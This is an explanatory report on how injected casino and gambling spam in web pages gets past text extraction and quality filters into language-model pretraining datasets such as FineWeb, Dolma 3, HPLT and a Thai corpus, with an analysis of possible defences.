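*WCXB* (Foley, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of Resiliparse and Trafilatura. The benchmark has 2,008 recent web pages, each with short snippets that a good extraction must contain and boilerplate snippets that it must leave out. On the main set of 1,497 pages, Resiliparse let through 22.8% of the unwanted snippets, compared with 6.6% for Trafilatura. Resiliparse also found more of the wanted snippets, 74.5% compared with 69.5%.

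These survival rates suggest that a casino block in a footer is more likely to reach Dolma 3 than FineWeb. They don't measure how often spam survives, because the snippets came from ordinary menus and notices, and Foley removed advertising tags from the pages beforehand.

Extractors can also differ greatly in how much text they keep. *DataComp-LM* found that Resiliparse keeps only about 10% more text per page than Trafilatura, but *FLUX* (2026), which used files from the same crawl as Graf and colleagues, got 279.4 billion tokens from Resiliparse and 136.7 billion from Trafilatura. The results probably differ because *DataComp-LM* averaged only over pages for which a tool returned text, so pages where Trafilatura returned nothing didn't lower its average.

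The choice of extractor also affects which pages the later filters keep. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran Resiliparse, Trafilatura and a third tool, jusText, on the same pages and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one tool, only 39% survived with more than one. The 5.5% filter rate from the simulation could therefore be quite different in a pipeline that uses Trafilatura with the same filters.

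Developers have little reason to choose the cleaner tool. Li and colleagues found that none of the three consistently did best on standard benchmarks, and they recommend keeping every page that survives with any of them, which produced up to 71% more tokens. When a page survives with several tools, one version of this method uses Resiliparse's text because it is the longest. If the extra text includes a spam footer, the method would keep that too.

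### From comments to hacked sites

The HalfLife formula would also work for a hacked site, with different terms. The chance that a page adds spam to the training data would be the share of pages that intruders have altered, times the chance that the crawler receives the altered version, times the chance that extraction keeps the spam, times the chance that the page passes the filters.

The simulation helps only with the last of these. Replacing the comments lowered the pass rate from 7.2% to 5.5%, and the filters judge whole documents, so a short casino block probably wouldn't change a page's chances much either. This inference could be wrong, because casino vocabulary may trigger rules that a polite question and answer does not, and pages with comments are mostly from blogs and news sites that run WordPress, which may pass the filters more or less often than a ministry's page. It also doesn't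 apply to pages that are entirely spam.

The other numbers don't carry over to hacked sites. The 3.4% describes comment sections and is unrelated to how often sites are hacked. The 71.9% describes text that replaced a visitor's comment, and the figure for a hidden footer could be much lower. The simulation has no equivalent of cloaking, because a site normally shows its comments to everyone.

Graf and colleagues note further limits that apply even to comments. They tested only Dolma 3's filters, and large AI companies' crawlers may collect and discard different pages than Common Crawl's crawler does.

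### Proposed remedies

Graf and colleagues propose several defences but did not test them. One is to remove comments before extraction or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Removing them requires no new technology, since Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* lists an option for whether to treat comment sections as main content, and Trafilatura can leave comments out. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a dataset of German academic websites, already uses Trafilatura in precision mode with comments turned off.

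Removing comments also removes discussion, some of it valuable. On a forum the comments are the content, and Foley found that tools which discard anything labelled as a comment lose most of it. On forum pages, Trafilatura scored 0.575 out of 1 and Resiliparse 0.758.

A tool that uses a language model to decide which parts of a page to keep might separate the two better. *AICC* (2025) reports that one such tool, MinerU-HTML, beat both Trafilatura and Resiliparse by a wide margin on forums and question-and-answer pages. In Foley's test, it led Resiliparse on forums only slightly, 0.794 to 0.758. It also took 1.57 seconds per page on a graphics processor, while Resiliparse took 0.028 seconds on an ordinary processor. At those speeds, the 2.2 billion pages of the November 2026 crawl would take MinerU-HTML about 109 years of processor time and Resiliparse about two.

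Handling comments separately would do nothing about casino links in the middle of an article or in a footer. Precision mode's rule against sections with many links is probably more useful for those.

Another proposal is to mark pages that accept anonymous posts, so that developers can give them less weight or check them more closely. This would affect about 23% of pages with comments, most of which presumably contain nothing planted. It would also miss hacked sites, because an intruder with a stolen password can alter a page that doesn't accept posts.

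Comparing snapshots of the same page over time is the most promising proposal for hacked sites. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages where new user-submitted text appears between crawls. The same check could cover the whole page. If the council's bin rules had stayed the same for three years and 60 words about slot machines then appeared in the footer, a simple comparison would find them, even if visitors couldn't see them.

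The check needs at least two captures of a page, and many pages have only one. *RefinedGAW* keeps the dates and addresses of every text and links to other versions from the same address, which a comparison requires. Only 32% of its 111 million distinct texts appeared in more than one crawl. The share of pages with an earlier version may be higher, because a page that changed between crawls counts as two texts. But a hijacked subdomain of new pages has no clean version to compare, and a news site's front page changes every day for legitimate reasons.

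Dolma 3 keeps the newest of several near copies, so any comparison between them would have to happen before deduplication removes the older, cleaner version. That would mean processing a much larger collection.

Website owners could also make comment spam harder to post by requiring accounts, limiting how often one visitor can comment, or using moderation tools. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comment software, so stricter default settings in WordPress would reach most of them. They wouldn't remove spam from crawls that Common Crawl has already published, and Dolma 3 uses crawls up to the end of 2024.

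## Tests of the filters that should remove spam

The simulation by Graf and colleagues suggests that a short casino block would rarely change a filter's decision about a page. Nobody appears to have tested this by adding casino links to good pages and scoring the pages with each filter separately. The evidence comes from the filters' published rules, tests on other kinds of text, and some arithmetic.

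### Site blocklists

A blocklist filter compares each page's web address with a list of banned sites. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model for phones, notes that developers commonly apply this filter before extracting text, so removing a blocked page takes almost no processing. The blocklist that Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb targets adult sites.

Blocklists work well against domains that casinos bought, but less well against hacked sites. A hack is temporary and a blocklist usually has no dates, so listing a hacked council site would remove years of clean captures along with the bad one. Hijacked subdomains are easier to block because the list can include the subdomain without the rest of the university's site, but somebody must first notice the hijack.

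A developer could instead keep only pages with a good reputation. *DataComp-LM* tested a filter that kept the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank. A model trained on those pages averaged 26.1 on benchmarks where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 27.5 for a model trained without the filter. The filter would also be a poor defence against injected spam, because spammers choose sites for the same reputation that it selects for.

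### Length and repetition rules

Penedo and colleagues chose FineWeb's own rules by experiment. They calculated more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, for a better and a worse version of the same 2013 crawl. They derived 16 candidate rules from values that were more common in the worse version, then tested the rules by training small models. The three rules they kept removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

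Suppose that, on the hypothetical council page, the bin rules fill 30 long lines ending in full stops, and the 60 casino words fill 12 unpunctuated lines of five words each.

| FineWeb removes a page if | The council page | Casino lines needed to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| 12% of its lines or fewer end in punctuation | 71% do | 220 |
| 67% of its lines or more are under 30 characters | 29% are | 61 |
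| 10% of its characters or more are in repeated lines | 0% to 10%, depending on the spam | 12, if all are the same |

Only the repetition rule comes close to removing the page. If the casino lines are all different, the rule has no effect. If the spammer pasted one line 12 times, those lines hold about 10% of the page's characters, which is right at the threshold, and the bin rules could go too. An earlier version of the rule, from the MassiveText dataset, has a threshold of 20% and would keep the page.

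An older rule from C4 deletes every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, which on this page would remove the 12 casino lines and leave the bin rules. When Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules one at a time, this one improved the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, more than any other. But it also deleted about 30% of all tokens, so they left it out and used the 12% rule in the table instead. That was reasonable, since most unpunctuated lines aren't spam, but the 12% rule keeps or discards whole pages and can't remove individual lines.

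*MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish model, found that rules about line lengths and punctuation do not remove spam written in grammatical sentences, including gambling text, advertisements, and text written to raise search rankings.

### Perplexity scores

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a document is. If the model gives the i-th of N words a probability pᵢ, the document's perplexity is

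exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

CC-100, an older multilingual dataset, keeps only text with low perplexity for a simple model trained on Wikipedia. A perplexity of 200 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely words.

The perplexity formula averages logarithms over the whole document, so a short stretch of very strange text has a limited effect. Suppose the bin rules alone have a perplexity of 200 and the casino block alone has 2,000. If the block makes up a tenth of the words, the page's perplexity is 200^0.9 × 2,000^0.1, or about 252, which is only about a quarter higher than that of the bin rules alone. Good pages on different subjects probably differ by more than that.

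Repetition may weaken the filter further. *DataComp-LM* measured perplexity with a small transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. A transformer can use earlier parts of a page to predict later ones. The Chinese news page in mC4 named the same lottery game 67 times. A transformer would probably predict the name poorly the first few times and well after that, so repeating spam could lower a page's perplexity.

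### Dilution in fastText classifiers

Many pipelines use fastText, a program designed for speed and described in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016). It stores a vector (a list of numbers) for every word. To classify a document, it averages the vectors of all the words and passes the result to a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds the products. The program can also give vectors to short word sequences, but it averages those too.

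If an article has 600 words and an intruder adds 60 words about a casino, the new average is

(600g + 60s) / 660 = g + (s − g)/11

where g is the average vector of the article's words and s is the average vector of the spam words. The document moves one eleventh of the way from the article to the spam, or about 9%.

Real vectors are long, but this example uses only two numbers. Suppose the classifier's weights are 5 and −2, and it converts the weighted sum to a probability with the logistic function.

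| Text | Average vector | Score | Probability of good quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 600-word article | (0.40, 0.10) | 1.80 | 0.86 |
| The 60 spam words alone | (−0.20, 0.90) | −2.80 | 0.06 |
| All 660 words | (0.35, 0.17) | 1.38 | 0.80 |

The classifier rates the spam by itself as almost certainly bad, but it gives the combined page a score of 0.80. With a threshold of 0.5, the intruder could add 385 casino words before the page failed.

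A strict threshold reduces this tolerance. *DataComp-LM* ranks documents by their fastText score and keeps the top 10%. If the cutoff were 0.82, the clean article would pass and the version with spam would fail. A strict threshold therefore helps with pages near the cutoff, but a page that scores well above it can contain a lot of spam and still pass.

The classifier in *DataComp-LM* also did not learn from examples of spam. Its good examples were instructions with answers, along with popular explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Its bad examples were random web pages that had already passed some filters, which probably included both bin collection pages and casino pages.

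Despite these weaknesses, fastText did better than every other filter that *DataComp-LM* compared, with a benchmark average of 30.2 against 29.0 for perplexity. It also takes very little compute. The *MoganBert-TR* team's early fastText classifiers did poorly, so the team trained a larger neural network, which processed about 96 documents a second. It then trained a new fastText classifier to copy the network's decisions, and this one processed about 8,880 documents a second. At those speeds, FineWeb's roughly 22 billion documents would take the larger network more than seven years and fastText about a month. The copy agreed with the larger network on 94.4% of documents it had not seen, but that figure measures how well it imitates the network, including the network's mistakes.

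### The 512-token window

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value. To build it, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B model score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, with instructions to focus on what a school pupil could learn. They then trained a much smaller classifier to predict these scores and kept the FineWeb pages it rated 3 or higher.

The small classifier can read only 512 tokens at a time. In divonysus's discussion thread, *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*, a user asked what happens to longer pages, and Hugging Face replied that the program cuts them off at the limit. The example code on the model's documentation page, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, does the same. The classifier therefore never scores the end of a long page.

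At about four tokens for every three words, the window holds roughly 384 words. The council page has 600, and its casino block is in the footer, past the end of the window, so the page gets the same score it would have had without the spam. Pages of ordinary length can exceed the window too. A sample of FineWeb that Henriksson and colleagues used has 10 billion tokens in 15 million documents, an average of 667 tokens each.

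A 60-word block of spam at the top of a page makes up 16% of what the classifier reads instead of 10%. BADIIS inserts its links at the top of hacked pages. If its list of links were 400 words long, the classifier would read nothing else, and the page would almost certainly fail even if the article underneath were good.

The limit is common in classifiers of this type. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes a quality classifier that also cuts each document to 512 tokens, which let it process 20,000 documents a second. FastText has no such limit and averages the whole document. A developer could also score a long page in several pieces and use the lowest score, but this would take more computation. Even with the cut, applying the FineWeb-Edu classifier once to FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours.

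Even within its window, the classifier makes many mistakes. Hugging Face's documentation page has a table of its errors on 46,867 test pages. At the threshold of 3, the classifier selected 3,513 pages, 834 of which (24%) Llama had rated below 3. Most of these were near misses that Llama had given a 2. The classifier also missed 1,660 (38%) of the 4,339 pages that Llama had rated 3 or higher. These numbers give an F1 score of 68% for educational pages. F1 combines the share of selected pages that were correct with the share of correct pages that were selected. Hugging Face reports an F1 of 82%, which matches the average of the 68% and the score for rejecting other pages, an easier task because most pages aren't educational.

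The council page would probably fail this filter with or without its casino block, since bin collection isn't a school subject. Spam is a greater risk on university and museum pages, which are more likely to pass.

### Wikipedia style and educational value

Classifiers of this kind also respond to how a page is written. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B, a large language model, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to change only the presentation, not the information. Then they scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

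| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Documents that rose from 2 or lower to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, Mixtral labels | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nvidia, Nemotron labels | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives the share of documents on which the FineWeb-Edu classifier would reverse its decision as about 7%, but the main text gives 6%. The 7% may be the figure for the Mixtral version, included by mistake. Either figure is large for this classifier, which selected only 7.5% of the pages in Hugging Face's test set. Rewriting would nearly double the number of pages it accepts.

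Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also took 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas, and the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area.

Some of the increase may reflect real improvements in the pages. A model that rewrites a messy page may drop menus and fix broken sentences, which could make the page better to learn from. If the new version is shorter, more of it also fits into the 512-token window. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 6% of documents passed the filter because of style alone.

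To find out whether the labels were at fault, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students score each of 100 documents, using the same instructions as the labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B. On average, the students' scores were 0.77 points lower than the model's. This suggests that the labelling model's scores are too high, and that the small classifier learned some of this bias. But the researchers chose documents whose scores had changed the most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

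None of this involved injected spam. A list of casino links doesn't resemble Wikipedia, so the result matters more for full pages of spam in good prose. Many of the doorway pages on hijacked subdomains contained Wikipedia text about gambling, which is already in the style that these classifiers score highly. A spammer who wanted to get into training data could have a chatbot rewrite the rest in that style.

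### Removing bad text instead of finding good text

Developers often describe a quality classifier as a way to find more text like their good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found that this description is misleading. They studied classifiers that learn to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web text. An ideal classifier of this kind would give document x the score

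s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding such a document in the good set and on the web. The ranking depends on the ratio of the two. If document A has a probability of 6 in the good set and 6 on the web (in some very small unit), its score is 0.5. If document B has 2 and 0.5, its score is 0.8. The classifier ranks B higher, although A is three times as typical of the good set, because A is also common on the web.

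Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with varying strictness. Models trained on more strictly filtered text generally did better on a test of school science questions. But for several of the good sets, they were worse at predicting the good documents themselves, and sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. Stricter filtering was therefore not making the data more like the good set. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from removing bad documents.

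In another experiment, they used a classifier to select the best 20% of the web text and treated that as a new good set, large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it answered 50.1% of the science questions correctly. They then used this set to train a second classifier and took the top 1% of what it selected, which raised the score to 53.8%.

This should work well against pages that consist entirely of casino spam. They are common on the web and rare in any set of good documents, so their ratio is very low. This is consistent with Wettig and colleagues' finding that selecting educational text removed most spam and advertising pages.

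If these classifiers help mainly by removing the worst documents, they won't be good at removing a page that is nine tenths useful. Nait Saada and colleagues also recommend using filters to remove bad data at scale, rather than to pick out a tiny "golden" subset. A developer who follows this advice will set a looser threshold, and more good pages with spam in their footers will pass. The researchers did not test mixed pages, so this is an inference from how the classifiers rank documents.

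### Good pages removed by mistake

Filters can also remove legitimate text about subjects common in spam. C4's filter discarded any page that contained even one word from a list of "bad words", so a page about breast cancer screening or sexual health could be removed for using a correct medical term.

A rule that removes every page containing a listed word will remove long, detailed documents more often than short ones, even if they are equally harmless. If a listed word appears in legitimate text once in every 10,000 words on average, a 500-word page has about a 5% chance of containing one, and a 5,000-word page has about a 39% chance.

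Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the documents that the list had removed from C4 and sorted them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Other groups concerned science, medicine and health, or law and politics. Grouping by vocabulary is imprecise, and some documents in the other groups may have deserved removal, but the list clearly removed a lot of ordinary text.

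A gentler version counts how often listed words occur. The filter in *From Data to Device* removes a document only if the share of profane words exceeds a threshold, so an isolated word has no effect. This protects the medical page, but it brings back the dilution problem. A 600-word page from a charity for gambling addicts might use words such as "casino", "slots" and "betting" 30 times, or 5% of its text. The council page might also have 30, all in its footer, so no threshold could keep the charity's page and remove the council's.

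The words are spread across the sentences of the charity's page but packed into a few lines of the council's. A filter could detect this difference if it looked at each line separately.

Classifiers make similar mistakes without a word list. The *MoganBert-TR* team found that its first fastText classifier discarded legitimate short texts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from training data, and compared a filter that removes whole documents with one that removes individual tokens. When the two filters made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the models trained on document-filtered data were worse at predicting papers on biology, a subject the researchers wanted to keep.

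### Filtering line by line

The main remedy for both kinds of error is to judge smaller pieces of text. If a classifier scores each line of the council page separately, the bin rules can't raise the casino lines' score or be removed because of them.

Henriksson and colleagues trained a small classifier on their GPT-4o mini labels of FineWeb lines and applied it to 10 billion tokens. They then trained small models (124 million parameters) on the unfiltered data, the data without its worst 8%, and the data without its worst 25%, five times each. The models trained on filtered data scored slightly higher on HellaSwag and reached the unfiltered models' best score about a third sooner. The filter removed all kinds of poor lines, including menus, reference lists and contact details, so we can't tell from these results how much removing spam contributed.

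When the classifier made mistakes, it usually labelled poor lines as clean. Henriksson and colleagues prefer this error to the reverse because it protects good text, but some spam lines will remain. The classifier also labels each line separately. This prevents dilution, but a casino's name in a list of links may look harmless without the rest of the list.

Line filtering also depends on where the lines break. If an intruder inserts 20 words of casino spam in the middle of an 80-word paragraph, the result is a single 100-word line. The filter must either keep the spam or delete the whole paragraph, just as a page-level filter must keep or delete the whole page.

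*LP Data Pipeline* (2024) describes a filtering step that needs no classifier and takes less compute. It groups documents by website and removes lines that recur within the same site, including advertising phrases that Resiliparse leaves in. It should also remove links that an intruder has pasted into hundreds of a blog's posts, but not spam that is on a single page or differs from page to page.

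Editing tools can make smaller cuts. In *UltraX*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a large model clean up sample pages and converted its changes into short commands, such as "remove lines 31 to 42" or "replace this phrase in line 8". They trained a small model to write the commands, which an ordinary program carries out. This takes much less computation than having a model rewrite every page, because the small model writes only a few commands for each. The replacement command could remove casino words from the middle of a paragraph, which a line filter can't do.

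Zhao and colleagues tested the method on five web datasets, including FineWeb. They trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens from each dataset. The method had the best average score on all five, with relative gains of more than 2% on several. The tool is meant to delete advertisements, among other things, but these scores again reflect all of its edits combined. The tool can also insert text to repair a damaged passage, so it can mistakenly add words that were never on the page.

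### Filtering token by token

Rathi and Radford took this approach furthest by classifying every token. Instead of spam, they tried to remove medicine, which they chose as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping related subjects such as biology.

Labelling individual tokens by hand would be very slow, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They identified 600 medical features in an existing Google model. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them. Finally, they trained a smaller classifier, which reads text in both directions, to reproduce the labels.

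They tested two ways to use the result. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model can't read it either.

The final classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 on test documents, and about 11% of its decisions differed from the reference labels. Those labels also contain errors, so the classifier may have been right in some of these cases. A classifier for whole documents had a higher F1 score, 0.941, but its task was easier, and removing a document that it correctly flags can still discard a lot of good text.

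Token filtering was much more effective than document filtering. Rathi and Radford measured the effect on medical knowledge by how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens was equivalent to dividing the computing power by more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing documents. Models trained on token-filtered text scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in unrelated subjects.

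To test the effect of label errors, Rathi and Radford reversed some of the classifier's decisions at random and trained new models on the results. Reversing 5% of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Even small increases like this made the filter much less effective, though additional errors had less effect once there were already many.

A weak classifier can still be useful if it removes tokens more readily, so that very little medical text gets through. This also removes more good text, but the researchers found that losing it harmed larger models less. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly worse than those trained on token labels.

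Applying these results to spam is an inference. On the council page, token filtering could keep every word about bins in the training data and exclude only the casino block, wherever the lines break. Missed text would probably matter less than in the medical experiment. Rathi and Radford wanted the model to learn as little medicine as possible, so even a small amount of missed text counted against the filter. A spam filter is useful even if it misses a tenth of the casino words, because it still removes the other nine tenths.

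Labelling injected spam might be harder than labelling medical terms, however, because it depends on the site. The same sentence about free spins is injected spam on a council's website but ordinary advertising on a casino's. A token classifier would need the page's address or an earlier capture of the page, as well as the text, to tell them apart.

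## Spam in languages other than English

Developers built and tested most of these filters on English text. Other languages bring extra problems, and some have more spam. Thai is unusually well documented because *Mangosteen* (Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter trained specifically for gambling pages and reports how many documents each step of the pipeline removed.

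### Less good text to dilute the spam

If a language has few good pages online, a given amount of spam makes up a larger share of its training data. Arabic is the sixth most widely spoken language, but it appears in only about 0.6% of pages in two Common Crawl releases from 2025, according to *TAHAKOM LLM GUIDELINES AND RECIPES* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025). Somali has far less text. The dataset described in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) has 819,322 documents after cleaning. The hijacked subdomains that Frieß and colleagues studied listed an average of 31,810 pages each, so one subdomain of that size full of Somali casino pages would have as many pages as about 4% of the documents in that dataset.

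Spammers have little reason to write in Somali, however, because they want customers. The languages most at risk are probably those with many gamblers and a modest supply of good text. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, describe a collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, built by a European research project from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. For each language they listed the five most common words, the five most common two-word phrases, and so on up to five words, leaving out any that began or ended with a word like "the". Several were about betting:

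| Language | Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | "slot online" | 33 million |
| Indonesian | "judi online" (online gambling) | 24 million |
| Azerbaijani | "mostbet" (a betting company) | 20 million |
| Dutch | "online casino" | 13 million |
| Slovene | "igralni avtomat" (slot machine) | 1 million |
| Khmer | "jackpot party slots" | 435,000 |

Spam is more concentrated in the Azerbaijani text than these totals suggest, because the collection contains much less Azerbaijani than Indonesian. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous version, which had 55 billion words of Indonesian and 2.6 billion of Azerbaijani. If both grew by about 80% in the new version, as the non-English text did overall, "mostbet" is roughly one in every 230 Azerbaijani words, while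 "slot online" occurs about once in every 3,000 Indonesian words.

The counts don't show how many pages the phrases came from or who put them there, and many may come from the betting companies' own sites. But all of this text had passed HPLT's filters. Oepen and colleagues also found that in some languages, signs of betting and adult content were more prominent than in the previous version. For most languages, the new version removes near copies across all crawls, an approach that left more junk in the FineWeb experiment. But deduplication may not be the cause, because the new version also draws on almost five times as much Common Crawl data.

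### Rules that assume spaces and full stops

Thai writers don't usually end sentences with a full stop, so FineWeb's rule about line endings would discard almost every Thai page, good or bad, and C4's older rule would delete almost every line. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues were right to leave out C4's rule, but they lost one of the few rules that can delete spam lines and keep the rest of the page.

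Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues raised the minimum length of a Thai document from 50 words to 200. They counted words with a fast word splitter, which finds where each Thai word begins and ends. In a sample of 200,000 documents, they found that most texts below 200 words were of poor quality or came from pornographic and gambling sites. One 81-word example repeats an offer of free credit five times among the names of slot games. Another, with 78 words, mixes baccarat with football boots and shirt sizes.

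Both examples use spaces to split the Thai word for baccarat into three pieces. The spammers may have been copying how people type it into a search box or trying to get past filters. A word list with only the usual spelling would miss it.

The higher minimum also removes a lot of ordinary text. About two fifths of the sample had fewer than 200 words, including an 80-word film summary. To justify the change, Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues compared perplexity. The median was 724 for documents of 21 to 170 words and 693 for documents of at least 171 words. The difference is statistically significant, but almost any difference would be with samples this large. The rule also fails to remove a block of casino spam at the end of a long page.

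*FineWeb2* takes a more general approach, setting filter thresholds automatically from statistics about each language, because one fixed set of rules can misfilter some languages. This can correct a length limit that doesn't suit a language, but it doesn't supply a list of Thai gambling terms, and Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues still found gambling pages in the Thai part of FineWeb2.

Developers who don't read a language can also damage its text without noticing. Burchell and colleagues found during testing that their pipeline had replaced Chinese punctuation with Latin equivalents, which lowered the models' scores. They suspect it did the same to Japanese and Korean.

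### Mistaken languages

Each language's filters run only on text that the pipeline has assigned to that language. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues tested three language identification programs on their 200,000 documents. One of them, a fastText model, classified 8,008 documents (4%) as Thai even though at most 40% of their characters were Thai, often with almost 100% confidence. The researchers replaced it with a rule that at least half of a document's characters must be Thai.

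The rule works for Thai because Thai has its own script, but it can't separate languages that share an alphabet, such as Bosnian and Serbian. In HPLT 3.0, the language identifier had no category for Serbian in Latin letters and labeled most of it Bosnian. When people checked the documents labeled Bosnian, they found that 66% to 75% were in another language.

A dataset for a small language can pick up spam written in a larger neighbouring language. Oepen and colleagues identified the language of each line in the dataset for Minangkabau, a language of Sumatra, and found that 3% of lines were in Minangkabau and 59% were in Indonesian. Any casino spam among the Indonesian lines would count as Minangkabau, so an Indonesian spam filter would never process it.

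Published accuracy scores are a poor guide to how well these programs handle spam. *OpenLID-v3* (2026), a report on a newer identifier, uses a test set that leaves out pornography, unnatural text and stray web page elements, and warns that this set can't measure performance on noisy web data. A list of casino brands with a few Indonesian words in between is probably harder to identify than any text in the test set.

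### Spam in one language on a site in another

Spam can be in a different language from its host site, as with the Thai gambling pages that Cyble found on sites in more than 30 countries. A Thai page on a Brazilian town's website would pass a Thai language filter and enter a Thai dataset. A shorter insertion, such as an Indonesian block on an English page, ends up in the English data.

Spam in a different language from the rest of the page should be easier to find. AlOtaibi and colleagues mention that Common Crawl has recorded up to three languages for each page since about mid-2018. A developer could use this record to list English-language council pages with Indonesian as a second language. The HPLT datasets also label the language of every line, which would show where on the page the foreign text is.

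A mismatch between a page's language and the country ending of its web address may be enough to identify whole pages of spam. In HPLT 3.0, 78% of Polish documents come from addresses ending in .pl, and Oepen and colleagues treat an odd mix of country endings as a possible sign of language identification errors. A Thai page on a .gov.br address is at least as suspicious. Embassies, tourist offices and bilingual councils would cause false alarms, so a person or a second filter would have to check the results. The method would also miss spam in the site's own language, such as Portuguese betting pages on Brazilian sites.

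### How the Thai gambling filter works

Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues adapted the pipeline from the first Dolma dataset, an English collection, and added two fastText classifiers, one for adult content and one for gambling. Labelling enough Thai pages by hand to train the classifiers would have taken too long, so they made a list of Thai words for each category and assigned a document to the category if it contained at least three different words from the list. For gambling, they also added documents that a large language model had judged to promote gambling. People then checked a random sample of the labels.

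Requiring three different words keeps a page that mentions one casino in passing from being labelled as gambling, but a news report about a raid on an illegal casino could easily contain three. The language model's labels should be better here, since the model was asked whether a page promotes gambling. However, those labels were used only to add gambling examples, not to remove ones the word list had labelled wrongly.

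The labelling rule may catch injected spam that the classifier misses. A 60-word casino block injected into a council page would probably contain three gambling words, so the rule would label the whole page as gambling. The classifier could still pass the page because the legitimate text dilutes the spam. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues report no accuracy figures for either classifier and did not test pages that mix spam with legitimate text.

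They ran the pipeline on Thai text from Common Crawl and, separately, on the Thai part of FineWeb2, which its developers had already filtered. These are the numbers of documents left after each step, in millions:

| Step | Common Crawl | FineWeb2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 202 | 35.9 |
| Language check | 175 | 35.9 |
| Quality rules | 35.6 | 19.1 |
| Deduplication | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Content filters | 25.1 | 17.1 |

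The quality rules account for 79% of the documents removed from Common Crawl and 89% of those removed from FineWeb2. The content filters, which cover gambling, adult content and personal information, removed only 0.9 million documents from Common Crawl and 0.8 million from FineWeb2. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues write that the quality rules and the gambling filter removed most of the text, but their table supports this only for the quality rules.

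These numbers don't measure how common Thai gambling spam is, because the content filters ran last, after the 200-word minimum had removed many short gambling pages. The paper doesn't report how many. Since that minimum removes short pages of every kind, the numbers also don't show that half of FineWeb2's Thai documents were spam.

The content filters removed 3.5% of the Common Crawl documents that reached them but 5.2% of the tokens, so the removed documents were longer than average. This would be expected if the short gambling pages had already been removed and the long ones had passed the quality rules.

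### What the Thai ablation can show

Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues ran an ablation, which adds or removes one component at a time to see what each contributes. For each stage of the pipeline, they trained a model with 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from that stage. They tested the models on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, and on a separate Thai benchmark. The SEA-HELM average combines a score for generating text with one for following instructions.

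| Training text | Generating text | Following instructions | SEA-HELM average | Thai benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Common Crawl | 3.09 | 11.00 | 7.04 | 2.08 |
| After the language check | 4.43 | 14.00 | 9.21 | 2.07 |
| After the quality rules | 12.29 | 23.00 | 17.64 | 2.50 |
| After deduplication | 6.59 | 18.00 | 12.29 | 2.52 |
| After the content filters | 10.60 | 25.00 | 17.80 | 2.53 |
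| FineWeb2 | 9.13 | 13.56 | 11.34 | 2.55 |
| FineWeb2 after the whole pipeline | 15.37 | 16.00 | 15.68 | 2.49 |

The content filters may be less effective than the SEA-HELM results suggest. The average rose from 12.29 to 17.80 when they were added, though they removed only 3.5% of the documents. The quality rules removed 80% and raised the average by 8.4 points, so the content filters would have had about two thirds of that effect while removing far less text. The score on the other benchmark hardly changed.

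Chance is a more likely explanation. The researchers trained one model on each version of the data, and a second model trained on a different 10 billion tokens might have scored several points higher or lower. The low score after deduplication may have been bad luck, in which case the next model just returned to the usual level. The final average is only 0.16 points higher than the average after the quality rules, and the text generation score is lower. The paper's abstract says the pipeline raised the text generation score from 3 to 11, but that score had already reached 12.29 before deduplication and content filtering.

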